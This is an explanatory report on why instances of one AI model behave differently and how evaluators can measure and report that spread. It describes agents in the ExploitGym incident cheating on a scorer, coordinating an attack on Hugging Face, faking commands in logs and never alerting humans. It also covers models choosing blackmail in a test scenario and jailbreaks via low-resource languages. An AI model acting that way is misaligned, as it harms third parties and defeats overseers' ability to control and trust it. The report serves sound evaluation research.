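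To measure how often the top token changes, Wu and Xu ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on 500 questions in nine set-ups and compared the first token of each answer. Changing only the batch size from 1 to 50 changed the top token on five questions, or 1.0%. Moving from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers changed it on three or nine questions, depending on the 16-bit format. Rounding most of the weights to 8 bits changed it on 22. Switching between two versions of the software for *attention*, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones, had the largest effect. Within one 16-bit format, this switch changed the top token on 40 questions, or 8.0%.

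In the five 16-bit set-ups that used the more precise attention software, answers changed on 7.7% to 23.1% of the 39 questions where the top two logits were less than 0.25 apart, and on none of the other 461. At a gap of 0.25 and a temperature of 1, the leading token is only about 1.3 times as likely as the next. Wu and Xu point out that a decision about whether to refuse a request can also be nearly tied. Safety testers are especially interested in these borderline requests, where the model's answers are most likely to depend on the software.

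A long reply gives near-ties many chances to occur. If each of 1,000 tokens has an independent 0.1% chance of flipping, the chance that none of them flips is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

Only about 37% of such replies would stay identical. The 1.0% from the batch experiment can't replace the 0.1% in this calculation, because it applies to the first token of an answer, and later tokens may be easier or harder to predict. A flipped token may also make no practical difference, as when a reply begins "The sofa" instead of "Your sofa".

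Whether these differences count as noise depends on what stays fixed. When Wu and Xu reran 25 of the questions, each set-up reproduced its own logits exactly, so the differences between set-ups were lasting when the batch was fixed. In a busy commercial service the batch changes with the traffic, so the shop would see the differences caused by the batch as noise. A difference caused by the number format would last until the provider changed the format.

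### The same file on two computers

Michelson, Muric and colleagues (2026), in *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment*, found much larger differences between two computers. They ran the same file of a small model, LFM2 2.6B, on a Mac and on a Qualcomm board of the kind a robot might carry. The model answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions about what a drone should do next. In one, a drone is searching for people near an airport in a rising crosswind, with a 30% battery reserve, and the model has to pick one of seven actions.

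The model gave different answers on the Mac and the board for 224 of the 1,999 questions, or about one in nine. Its accuracy was nearly the same on both, at 69.3% on the Mac and 68.3% on the board. Of the 224 questions, the model was right only on the Mac for 79 and only on the board for 59, and it gave two different wrong answers for the other 86. The gains and losses mostly cancelled out, so comparing the two accuracy figures would miss nearly all of the changes.

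Michelson and colleagues reran 20 of the affected questions three times on each computer, and every difference recurred, so these changes were not noise. The computers still gave different answers when they received the same token numbers, which rules out a difference in how they prepared the text. But the computers also used different software to run the model, so the study doesn't show how much the chips contributed.

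Another model in the same test, Qwen2.5 1.5B, changed only 56 answers, although it was smaller and much less accurate. So 224 changed answers is not typical of small models, and it is even weaker evidence about the large models that developers describe in system cards.

Two instances can also give the same answer with different confidence. H2O Lightning 4B gives a probability for each option, and the Mac and the board gave the same answer to 97 of 100 questions. But on 32 of the questions at least one probability differed by more than 0.01, and the largest difference was 0.17. If a drone acts only when the probability is above 0.5, a shift of that size could change whether it acts.

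Some published disagreement rates are much higher because the researchers set out to cause disagreement. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared medical models on a single processor with the same models spread over several. In one test, the single-processor version labelled an image as an abdominal CT scan and the two-processor version labelled it as a chest X-ray. For models that read both images and text, the researchers altered each image slightly to try to make the single-processor version right and the distributed version wrong. They succeeded on 32% to 98% of images, depending on the set-up. These percentages measure how easily such images can be made on purpose, so a hospital shouldn't read them as error rates for ordinary scans.

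### Compression and serving faults

Providers often *quantize* a model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. The compressed copy has slightly different weights but often keeps the same name, so customers may think they are using the model that the developer tested.

The cost of compression varies widely between models. Michelson and colleagues measured accuracy on the drone questions at 16 and 4 bits.

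| Model | Accuracy at 16 bits | Accuracy at 4 bits | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2 2.6B | 69.60% | 68.35% | −1.25 |
| Granite 4 H Micro | 56.50% | 55.15% | −1.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.20% | 60.90% | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61.80% | 53.60% | −8.20 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 36.45% | 16.45% | −20.00 |

Llama's small gain could easily be chance, but the losses for Qwen2.5 3B and SmolLM2 are far too large for chance to explain. A report on the 16-bit versions would mislead a customer of the 4-bit versions about what the 4-bit versions can do.

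A conversion can also fail outright. In this study, the first 4-bit version of Google's Gemma 3n E4B produced invalid numbers instead of logits. A broken copy can still return something that looks like an answer, so a careless tester might have recorded the model as weak. After the researchers converted the model from a different number format, it scored 70.20%, the best result of any text-generating model they tested on the Mac.

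Outsiders can check whether a provider serves the model it advertises. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) statistically compared replies from commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models with replies from the weights Meta had released. Of 31 combinations of provider and model, 11 produced a different distribution of replies from the released weights. The test can't identify the cause of a difference, which might be compression, altered settings or a fault.

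Developers' own services have such faults too. In September 2025, Anthropic described three bugs that had made some of Claude's replies worse over the previous weeks. One sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but a later change in how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers raised this to 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts.

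The routing bug gave some users repeated trouble while others noticed nothing, which made the reports confusing. Anthropic's system tended to keep sending a user to the same server, so someone who had reached the wrong one was likely to reach it again. Anthropic acknowledged that its own evaluations had not detected the decline users were describing.

### System prompts, tools and memory

The causes so far can make instances behave differently even when they read the same text. Changing the text can have a much larger effect. In peralice's experiment, adding a line to the prompt sharply cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating. The line affected every instance that received it in the same way, so more runs would not have removed the difference between instances with and without it.

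Instances of the same model can behave differently because companies give them different system prompts, and the difference can last as long as the prompts differ. The furniture shop tells its assistant to settle every complaint in one reply. A rival shop might tell the same model to pass any question about dates to a person. If the first assistant invents dates and the second doesn't, a report that gives one rate for the model describes neither well. Harnesses and safeguards can cause similar differences, since they affect what the model reads and which replies reach the customer.

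Tools change both what a model can do and what it reads. Without access to the order database, the assistant can only reply that it doesn't know when the sofa will arrive, but with access it may find a blank date field and treat that as a problem it has to solve. Two instances with the same tools can also read different records, and one that gets a misleading record may base its later steps on the mistake.

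Memory can turn a chance response into a habit. For example, an assistant might happen to promise delivery "within two weeks", see that the customer is pleased, and save a note that this answer works. Every later session then starts with that note. A second assistant with identical weights and instructions might happen to admit that it doesn't know the delivery date, and save the opposite lesson. Within a month, the two could respond quite differently to the same email.

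*Cognitive Cells* (Ferreira, 2026) proposes studying groups of model copies that all have the same frozen weights, changing only how many copies there are and how they communicate. This makes the effect visible, because any specialisation that develops must come from what is in the copies' memories.

### Language and long conversations

Users supply much of a model's input and choose its language. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated harmful requests into languages that are rare in training data, such as Zulu and Scottish Gaelic. For 79% of the requests, at least one translation got a harmful answer, compared with less than 1% for the English originals. A test in English alone would have missed this gap. GPT-4 is an old model, and the 79% counts the best of several translations, so the gap may be much smaller for a current model and a single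 language.

Long conversations can weaken the effect of a system prompt. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that two chat models of the time drifted noticeably from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. They attribute the drift to a decline in the model's attention to the system prompt as the conversation gets longer. If this also happens to the shop's assistant, its reply to the tenth message of a dispute may follow the shop's rules less closely than its first reply did.

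A conversation's subject affects the model's behavior, as does its length. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a pattern in the internal activity of open-weight models that tracks how closely a model keeps to its usual assistant role. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or ones that pushed the model to reflect on its own nature, often moved it away from that role. Ordinary work such as coding tended to keep it there.

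An instance that has talked with a lonely person for weeks may behave differently from one that has spent those weeks fixing software. Tests that send one message to a fresh instance only measure how both behaved at the start.

### Other agents

Instances can also change one another's behaviour. In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, the test of hacking skill, and meant to keep them isolated. About 1,200 of them shared an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

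About 95% of the agents involved ran on one internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, so most presumably had the same weights. Yet some joined the attack, others didn't, and a few directed hundreds of other agents.

The agents that looked for a way to cheat, and came across the other agents while doing so, usually had an impossible task. ExploitGym estimates that about 30% to 40% of its targets can't be broken into in the way the task requires. An agent stuck on one of these targets had a reason to look for ways around the scoring, and agents with solvable tasks didn't have that reason.

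Timing seems to have mattered more than any difference in willingness. Of the 1,200 agents, 700 took part in the attack. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew quickly joined, and at most 53 stayed out. About 450 of the roughly 500 non-participants were therefore not active on the board during that period, and nobody knows whether they would have joined or declined if they had been.

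An agent's remaining budget (how much longer it could work) also affected its role. The agent that started the board later met another with the same task and a much larger budget, and gave it its findings. The second agent then coordinated much of the board's work before the attack, and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Agents on the board also recruited others with little budget left for experiments that could ruin the recruits' own chances of passing, because they were more useful for this.

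An AI classifier sorted the stated motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, 25 were following an assignment or sharing out work, and 21 wanted to help other agents. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels closely, so the counts are only a rough guide.

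Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another concluded that the activity was malicious and refused to take part. A third kept taking part but avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. In a separate case, an agent asked the board whether it should email a stranger to request access to data, and dropped the idea after another agent objected. The investigators' search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that actually alerted one.

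The investigators can't tell from the record how much any of these circumstances mattered. OpenAI selected the transcripts because the agents had used the board or showed signs of the intrusion, so the investigators couldn't compare them with the tens of thousands of agents that never found the board. The investigators also had no access to the main model. To learn whether the one outright refusal happened by chance or was a lasting result of that agent's history, someone would need to restart the agent many times from just before it decided. The same method could show whether agents would have joined without messages from others.

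Training may also explain part of what happened. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could be why they treated requests on the board as instructions. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

The analysis covered far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, which may have made their account too charitable. The final choices of many agents are also unknown, because those agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, probably when something outside the board shut them down.

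### Errors that copies share

Much of the board's work rested on the mistaken belief that a scorer would read the agents' transcripts to check how they had got each answer. The agents had drawn this conclusion from the paper that describes ExploitGym, but as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI used no such check. Hundreds of agents with different tasks and histories worked on ways to fool the scorer they expected. Some probably reached this belief by reading the same paper with the same weights, and others by reading one another's messages.

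Communication did correct some mistakes. Some agents suspected that a memory shortage was making their workspaces restart, but the theory lost support after others reported restarts without a shortage. Communication helped here because the agents had different evidence to share. Evidence about the scorer was much harder to get, since each agent normally stopped running once it had submitted its answer.

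Copies with the same weights have the same gaps in their knowledge and tend to misread the same sentence in the same way. Sampling gives different answers only where the model spreads its probability across several answers. If the model puts 99% of its probability on a wrong answer, about 99 out of 100 copies will give that answer.

Suppose five copies vote on each question and each is right 80% of the time. The majority would be right about 94% of the time if their errors were independent, but only 80% if they always failed on the same questions. The design-effect formula for related test questions, applied to copies, gives a rough estimate for cases in between. If the correlation between their errors is 0.3, five copies provide about as much information as 2.3 independent ones, and adding more copies can't raise that above about 3.3.

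Ferreira found the same pattern in experiments with models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, where extra copies helped only if their errors were not too correlated. On open-ended questions, voting could do better than the simple theory predicted, because the wrong answers were scattered and rarely outvoted the right one. Letting the copies debate, share a workspace or revise one another's answers did no better than voting with the same amount of compute. Larger models may benefit more from discussion.

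Shared errors also help testers, since a fault found in one instance probably exists in others. But these errors make copies poor at checking one another. If the furniture shop has a second instance review each reply, that instance may see the same blank delivery field and accept the same plausible date. The check would be stronger if the reviewer could also see the delivery company's schedule, which the first instance lacked.

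## Measuring differences between instances

Suppose 1,000 companies each run an assistant on the same model, the assistants all handle the same number of tasks, and 1% of all tasks fail. Every assistant could be failing on 1% of its tasks, or ten could be failing on every task while the other 990 never fail.

Whether testers notice the ten bad deployments depends on how they divide their tests. The table shows four ways to split 1,000 tests among deployments picked at random.

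| Deployments tested | Tasks in each | Chance of missing all ten bad deployments |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 90% |
| 100 | 10 | 35% |
| 500 | 2 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0% |

Testers who pick ten deployments will usually see no failures. If they then treat the 1,000 tests as independent, the rule of three will put the failure rate below about 0.3%, although the true rate is 1%. If one of the ten deployments is bad, they will report a rate of 10%.

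Testing each of the 1,000 deployments once catches every one that always fails, but testers will see about ten failures whether ten deployments always fail or all of them fail 1% of the time. Giving each failed deployment a second task would distinguish the two cases, because a deployment with a 1% failure rate will almost certainly pass.

### Choosing the unit

Testers first have to decide what counts as one instance, because that determines what they keep the same when they repeat a test.

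| Unit | What stays the same in each repeat | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation | The messages so far, the system prompt and the tools | Is this customer likely to get an invented delivery date? |
| A user's assistant | Its saved memory, system prompt and tools | Does this assistant invent dates more often than others? |
| A long-running agent | The files, notes and permissions it has built up | Will it still respect its limits in its third week? |
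| A group of agents | The members' starting states and their means of communication | How often does a group like this start to cheat? |

A unit of analysis that is too small can make the evidence look much stronger than it is. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but their decisions to join were not independent. Wijk and colleagues examined 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work that traced back to a single coordinator. The incident is therefore closer to one observation than to 700 for estimating how often groups of agents launch such attacks.

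The unit also includes the service that runs the model. *Identical Runs, Different Results* fixed the version of each coding agent and the name of each model, but couldn't fix the software build, server load or routing behind a hosted model. It therefore describes its results as variation in the whole system of agent, model and service.

Ferreira recommends freezing the unit and publishing its specification before a series of experiments begins. Researchers who redesign the prompts, roles and memory for each study can't combine their results, because each study measures a different thing. However, researchers can't adapt a frozen unit to each task.

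### Sampling contexts and repeating runs

An instance's *context* is everything it starts from, such as its instructions, history, memory and tools. Where possible, testers should draw contexts at random from real use, as deployment simulation does with conversations. But a random sample of messages overrepresents busy instances, because an assistant that answers 1,000 messages a day is 100 times as likely to contribute any given message as one that answers ten. Such a sample is best for predicting the number of incidents, but to predict how many customers have a bad assistant, it is best to sample instances at random.

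Some important contexts are rare, such as disputes that run to 50 messages. Testers can include more of these and then give each one less weight in the average.

They then run each context several times. Suppose they work in rounds, running every context once per round. The failure rate in context $c$ and round $r$ is

$$y_{cr} = \mu + C_c + R_r + E_{cr}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average and $C_c$ is the lasting effect of the context. $R_r$ affects every context in the same round, as a server fault one afternoon might. $E_{cr}$ contains the interaction between context and round, along with any remaining chance variation. If these three effects have variances $\sigma_C^2$, $\sigma_R^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$, the average over $n_C$ contexts and $n_R$ rounds has a variance of

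$$\frac{\sigma_C^2}{n_C} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{n_R} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{n_C\, n_R}$$

If the runs don't share rounds, the last two terms merge into a single term for runs, divided by $n_C n_R$.

In an invented example, the standard deviations are 6 points for contexts, 1 point for rounds and 12 points for everything else. Running 20 contexts 50 times each gives a standard error of 1.4 points. Running the same contexts 500 times each lowers it only to 1.35, despite taking ten times as many runs. Running 200 contexts five times each lowers it to about 0.7 with the same total number of runs as the first design.

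To estimate how much contexts differ, testers compare the variation between contexts with the variation among runs of the same context. If $MS_{\text{within}}$ is the average variance among runs of one context, and $MS_{\text{between}}$ is $n_R$ times the variance of the contexts' averages, then

$$\hat\sigma_{\text{within}}^2 = MS_{\text{within}}, \qquad \hat\sigma_{\text{between}}^2 = \frac{MS_{\text{between}} - MS_{\text{within}}}{n_R}$$

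The subtraction is necessary because averages of a few runs would differ by chance even if the contexts had no effect. The estimate for contexts can come out negative, and researchers usually then set it to zero. An estimate of zero may only mean that the sample was too small to detect a difference.

The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, is the share of the total variance that lies between contexts:

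$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{between}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{between}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{within}}^2}$$

If testers score each failure as 1 and each success as 0, the total variance of the scores across the 1,000 companies' tasks is 0.0099 in both patterns. The ICC is 0 when every deployment fails 1% of the time, because all the variance is within deployments. When ten deployments always fail and the rest never do, all the variance is between deployments and the ICC is 1.

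### Generalizability theory

Researchers in educational testing handle problems like this with *generalizability theory*, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. It splits measurement error by source. A student's essay mark, for example, might depend on the marker, the topic and the day as well as on how well the student writes. Classical test theory combines all measurement error into one term, as *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains.

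The student is the *object of measurement*, and the marker, topic and day are *facets*. A generalizability study estimates how much variance comes from each facet and each interaction. A decision study then uses those estimates to predict how reliable a different design would be, such as one with two markers instead of one. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which covers audits of the brands that language models recommend, uses a decision study to show whether an audit needs more repeated queries, more models or both.

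The theory also distinguishes two kinds of error, which *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) defines for ratings of patients. For AI models tested in the same $n_C$ contexts, with $n_R$ separate runs in each, they are

$$\sigma_\delta^2 = \frac{\sigma_{MC}^2}{n_C} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{n_C\, n_R}, \qquad \sigma_\Delta^2 = \sigma_\delta^2 + \frac{\sigma_C^2}{n_C}$$

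Here $\sigma_{MC}^2$ measures how far contexts affect models differently, and $\sigma_E^2$ is the variance between runs. The relative error $\sigma_\delta^2$ affects comparisons between models. The absolute error $\sigma_\Delta^2$ also includes how much harder some contexts are for every model. With $\sigma_M^2$ as the variance between models, the two reliability coefficients are

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_\delta^2}, \qquad \Phi = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_\Delta^2}$$

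If the testers happen to choose contexts that raise every model's failure rate by five points, the ranking stays the same, but a claim that one model fails less than 2% of the time could be badly wrong. The same test can therefore be reliable for choosing between models but unreliable for checking whether one meets a threshold.

The method needs repeated runs to separate an interaction from chance. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) analysed 14,400 essay scores, one for each combination of 300 people, two tasks and 24 versions of an automated marker, and so had to treat the highest-order interaction as error.

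### How much variation studies have found

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied generalizability theory to the safety scores of five models on four benchmarks, using four scaffolds, which are different ways of organising a model's work on a task. The generalizability coefficient was 0.25, where 1 would mean perfectly reliable differences between models. The interaction between model and benchmark accounted for 58.8% of the variance, so which model looked safer depended heavily on the benchmark.

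A decision study predicted that using 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise the coefficient to only 0.51. But with only five models, the 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.88. The result is a reason to distrust safety rankings based on a few benchmarks, but the interval is too wide to tell how unreliable those rankings are.

Studies of agents have found a lot of variation between runs. In *Business Arena* (2026), agents traded in a simulated marketplace, with ten runs per model. Differences between models explained 64.8% of the variation in final wealth, and differences between runs of the same model explained the other 35.2%. A single run had an estimated reliability of 0.626, which implies about 0.94 for an average of ten runs. But all the models traded in the same simulated world, so these figures don't show whether the models would rank the same way in another one.

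In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) also varied the agent's configuration. They gave coding agents four scientific tasks, such as estimating the redshift of galaxies from images, for which other researchers had already built specialist models. They changed how much they told the agent about the specialist model, whether it reasoned before acting, how firmly they prompted it to check its answer, its time limit and the size of its underlying model. They ran each of the resulting 432 configurations five times on each task.

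Among runs that made a genuine attempt, about 54% of the variance in scores was between repeats of the same configuration. Including completed runs that did little better than a trivial answer raised the figure to about 61%. Neither figure includes runs that ran out of time, which made up 38% of the runs on one task and which a customer would also count as failures.

The information given to the agent had the largest effect of the five choices, ahead of model size. Some effects depended on other settings. For example, extra time raised the largest model's scores but lowered those of the two smaller models, perhaps because the smaller models spent it on unproductive approaches. When the researchers reran the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit had the largest effect. Testers who change one setting at a time, or use only one model, would miss such differences.

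Repeating runs has a limited effect when most of the variance is between tasks. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured ICCs (the share of variance between tasks) from 0.59 to 0.95 on a programming benchmark. Even unlimited repeats on the same tasks would therefore reduce the variance of a model's average score by only 5% to 41%.

These percentages aren't comparable across studies, because each depends on what else the researchers varied. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim et al., 2025) recommends reporting the ICC and the variance between runs of the same question alongside accuracy. The ICC alone could mislead, because adding very easy and very hard questions raises it without making the agent more consistent. Adding them doesn't change the variance between runs of each original question.

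Consistent behaviour can still be wrong. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) analysed 8,000 agent runs and found that the agents were right 82% to 87% of the time on tasks they approached in nearly the same way every time, compared with 41% to 65% on tasks where they took at least four different routes. But among hard tasks, the grader marked 52 of 61 consistent cases wrong. About 30% of those 52 were correct answers in an unexpected form.

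### Restarting from a saved point

When an instance fails once, testers can find out whether the failure was likely by restoring the instance's state from just before it and rerunning from there many times. Suppose the furniture shop's assistant invents a delivery date in its eighth reply. Testers restore the conversation to the point before that reply and generate the reply 100 more times. If only two of the new replies contain an invented date, the original failure was unlikely, but if 90 do, something in the conversation or the configuration makes it likely.

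Testers can then restart from earlier points to look for the cause. If the rate is 4% before the assistant reads a note in its memory and 88% afterwards, the note is probably responsible. They can check by deleting the note and rerunning the conversation.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used this method to study why models resort to blackmail in an invented scenario. They took 20 runs that ended in blackmail from each of four open-weight models, and generated 100 continuations from each sentence of the models' reasoning. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" had almost no effect on the outcome. Sentences that set out a plan for the blackmail had a larger effect. Someone who read only one transcript could easily have concluded that self-preservation was the cause.

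When researchers change a model's reasoning, the results also depend on where the replacement text comes from. Macar and colleagues wrote sentences by hand to discourage blackmail, and these had little effect. Alternatives that the model had produced from the same point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail.

Restarts can also show how much an early chance event affects an instance's later answers. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked two models to reason about cases such as whether a player in a game of Werewolf was the werewolf. For each case, they generated five pieces of reasoning and then asked for a probability five times after each one. About half the variance in the answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. All five started from the same prompt and weights, so they differed by chance,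 but each affected every answer that followed it.

Restarts take a lot of resources, so testers may have only a few from each point. *RESCUE* (2026), which restores robots to saved points to see whether they can recover from trouble, estimates cautiously in such cases. It uses the lower quartile of the plausible success rates, so three successes in four restarts count as about 58% instead of 75%. A cautious estimate of a misconduct rate would use an upper estimate instead.

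The restored instance must also match the original. A database may have changed since the save, or a simulated tool may return different results. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which restarts software agents during training, warns that averaging more samples can't generally remove a systematic error caused by imperfect replay. Testers can check for mismatches by replaying the recorded steps several times, then discard saved points that don't reproduce the original results.

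Restarting one instance doesn't show how many others are in a similar state. If testers find a faulty note in one assistant's memory, they still need to check a sample of other assistants to learn how common such notes are.

### Reporting the spread

Along with the average failure rate, a developer should report the standard deviation of failure rates between contexts, the rate in the worst 1% of contexts, and what those worst contexts have in common. If the deployments at all 1,000 companies fail 1% of the time, the standard deviation is zero and the rate in the worst 1% is 1%. If ten deployments always fail and the rest never do, the average is still 1%, but the standard deviation is about 10 percentage points and the rate in the worst 1% is 100%.

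Bad luck makes some contexts look worse than they are, so testers can't take the worst rate directly from their results. If all 1,000 deployments fail 1% of the time and testers give each one ten tasks, about 96 will fail at least once and so show a failure rate of 10% or more. Testers should rerun the worst-looking contexts and report the rates from the new runs. They also need about 300 randomly sampled contexts to have a 95% chance of including at least one from the worst 1%.

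Testers can record details such as the language, the length of the conversation and the tools to find what the worst contexts have in common. Wu and Xu propose a similar breakdown for changes to the software that runs a model. Under their proposal, the provider sets limits on how far behaviour may change in each part of its traffic, such as medical questions or requests where two answers are nearly tied. If the new software exceeds a limit in one part, the provider can send that part to the old version.

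### Why such measurements are difficult

Nobody can list every context in which a model will be used, so even a large sample represents only the uses its source covers. A new product or a new kind of attack can create contexts that existing logs don't include. Testers can fill some of these gaps by writing unusual contexts themselves, but they can't say how common those contexts will be.

Logs of real use are mostly private, so outsiders usually have to rely on what developers agree to share. Even full logs can be wrong. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, because some agents had learned to make it look as if they had run a different command. The cases they saw were all small, but an investigator who restarted an agent from such a record would not be recreating what really happened.

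An assistant with memory may store notes about a test, so the second test measures a slightly different instance. Testers can avoid this by saving the assistant's state once and running each test on a fresh copy. But the results then show how the assistant behaved on the day it was saved, and its memory may be quite different a month later.

A group of agents is even harder to copy, because its members affect one another. Testers would have to save the state of every agent, every shared file and every message in transit, then run the whole group again. One group of 1,000 agents takes as much compute as 1,000 separate agents, but it counts as only one observation of how such groups behave.

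Time and money also limit work on single agents. Wiedmann and colleagues' main experiment used 8,640 runs, each with a time limit of 5 to 20 minutes, for a total of at most about 1,700 hours. The same number of week-long runs would take about 166 years, though testers could run many at once. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 in free API credits to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

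Any result can also go out of date when the developer changes a system prompt, a safeguard or the model behind a product name. *Toward Agentic Governance* (2026), a study of agents in online forums, notes that the version a provider serves can change between calls without the operator noticing. Testers can rerun a fixed set of contexts each week to detect such changes, though the set won't reflect new kinds of use.

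### Whether the model or the instance is the right unit

Some of the difficulty would disappear if differences between instances were only noise around a single tendency of the model, and there is some evidence that they are. In *Business Arena*, most of the variation in results was between models. Smolin and Wilder could still predict a model's decisions about a case from answers that followed different reasoning. Instances share their training, and a developer that wants to change them all has to change the model. A single rate per model is also much easier to compare than thousands of rates for different configurations.

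Smolin and Wilder's predictions were generally better when the answers and decisions followed the same piece of reasoning. Wiedmann and colleagues conclude that researchers should evaluate the configured system, because the effect of one setting can depend on another. A lasting difference is also more than random variation to the people it affects.

Treating every configured instance as its own unit has drawbacks too. A developer can't test them all, and a result for one configuration may be of little use once someone edits its prompt. This approach could also let a developer blame every failure on the customer's settings, even when the same settings would cause no trouble with another model.

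In generalizability theory, the two views differ in the object of measurement. Differences between contexts are a source of error if the object is the model, but they are what the test is meant to measure if the object is the configured instance. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) offers a ratio for a similar problem, in which a model's measured preferences depend on the method of asking. The ratio is the variance from models ranking outcomes differently under different methods, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance from each model's stable preferences. A value near 1 means the result describes a model paired with a method and reveals little about the model alone. Testers could calculate the same ratio with contexts in place of methods.

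Which unit to use depends on the decision. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs its rate across all expected contexts, including the worst ones, while the furniture shop needs the rate for its own configuration. Both can use restarts and substitutions to trace a failure's source. A failure that rarely recurs on restart was mostly chance. If it recurs but stops when testers give the same model a different context, the original context contributes to it. If it continues across many contexts but stops when they substitute another model, the problem lies mainly with the original model.

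## Writing a report that readers can interpret

A developer can run a sound test and still publish a result that readers can't interpret, for example by leaving out the configuration or the number of distinct scenarios. Several research groups and government bodies have written reporting standards to prevent this. These standards cover the test itself in much more detail than how its results relate to real use.

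### What the existing standards ask for

One of the most detailed is STREAM, the 28-item checklist that Reed and colleagues used in their audit. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published it in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It covers only benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, though they expect it to be fairly easy to extend to areas such as cybersecurity.

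Two other proposals, *EvalCards* and Evaluation Cards, have confusingly similar names. *EvalCards* is a short form that a developer fills in when it releases a model. Evaluation Cards is the scheme behind the database that Reuel and colleagues built, and it covers a test from its design to its later reuse. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the circumstances of a test, such as who ran it and who paid them.

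NIST AI 800-2 is voluntary guidance on automated benchmark tests. NIST took comments on the first draft until March 31, 2026, and NAAIMES still linked to that draft in its own guidance in July. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), gives broader advice to evaluators of every kind, including developers, government bodies and independent researchers.

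The table compares the six by the questions they help a reader answer. The entries for the NIST draft are based partly on Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which responds to the draft practice by practice.

| Question | STREAM | Evaluation Cards | *EvalCards* | Audit Cards | NIST draft | ISED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the developer claim? | The capability and threat that the test bears on | Goals, property tested, context | The ability or risk behind each score | Scope, goal and assumptions | An objective set first; claims with qualifications | Purpose and context of use |
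| What did the testers test? | Model version, active safeguards, elicitation, number of items, an example | Settings, harness version, test set, attempts | Languages, input and output types, prompting | Model alone or with a harness; testers' access and resources | Protocol settings, including trials per item | Version, settings, prompts, datasets |
| How did they score it? | Scoring rule, origin of the grading criteria, agreement between graders | Scoring rule, traced to a part of the benchmark | Name of the metric | Why the score bears on the goal | Results for each item; transcripts | Formula or code, the judge model and its prompt, human checks |
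| How sure is the result? | Uncertainty, number of runs, results under other conditions | Differences between sources | No field | Limitations | Statistical analysis of uncertainty | Confidence intervals and systematic errors |
| Who ran the test? | Details of human graders and human test-takers | Developer or third party | Assumes the developer | Expertise, background, selection and pay | Addresses evaluators of any kind | Conflicts of interest |
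| What decision followed? | Conclusion, what would overturn it, time to interpret results, disagreements | No group of items for this | No field | Independent review; when the result expires | Aims to inform buyers and deployers | Not in its minimum list |

The sample card that *EvalCards* provides for OLMo 2, an open model, shows the weakness of the short form. It has nine rows for capabilities and one for safety. The safety row gives a score of 80.6 on a combination of six datasets but lists the metric as "N.A", so a reader can't tell whether 80.6 is a refusal rate, an average of six different scores or something else.

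Evaluation Cards is much more exact about what a number refers to. In an example from Reuel and colleagues, GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on MATH is its accuracy on the advanced part of a version of MATH called MATH-500, within one particular collection of benchmarks. A rival model's "MATH" score may come from a different part, in which case the two scores would not be comparable.

STREAM covers the decision in the most detail. Its last group of items includes how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreement about what the results meant. Both would help a reader judge a verdict such as "threshold not reached", because a conclusion that experts reached in two days over a colleague's objections deserves less trust than one that everyone supported after a month.

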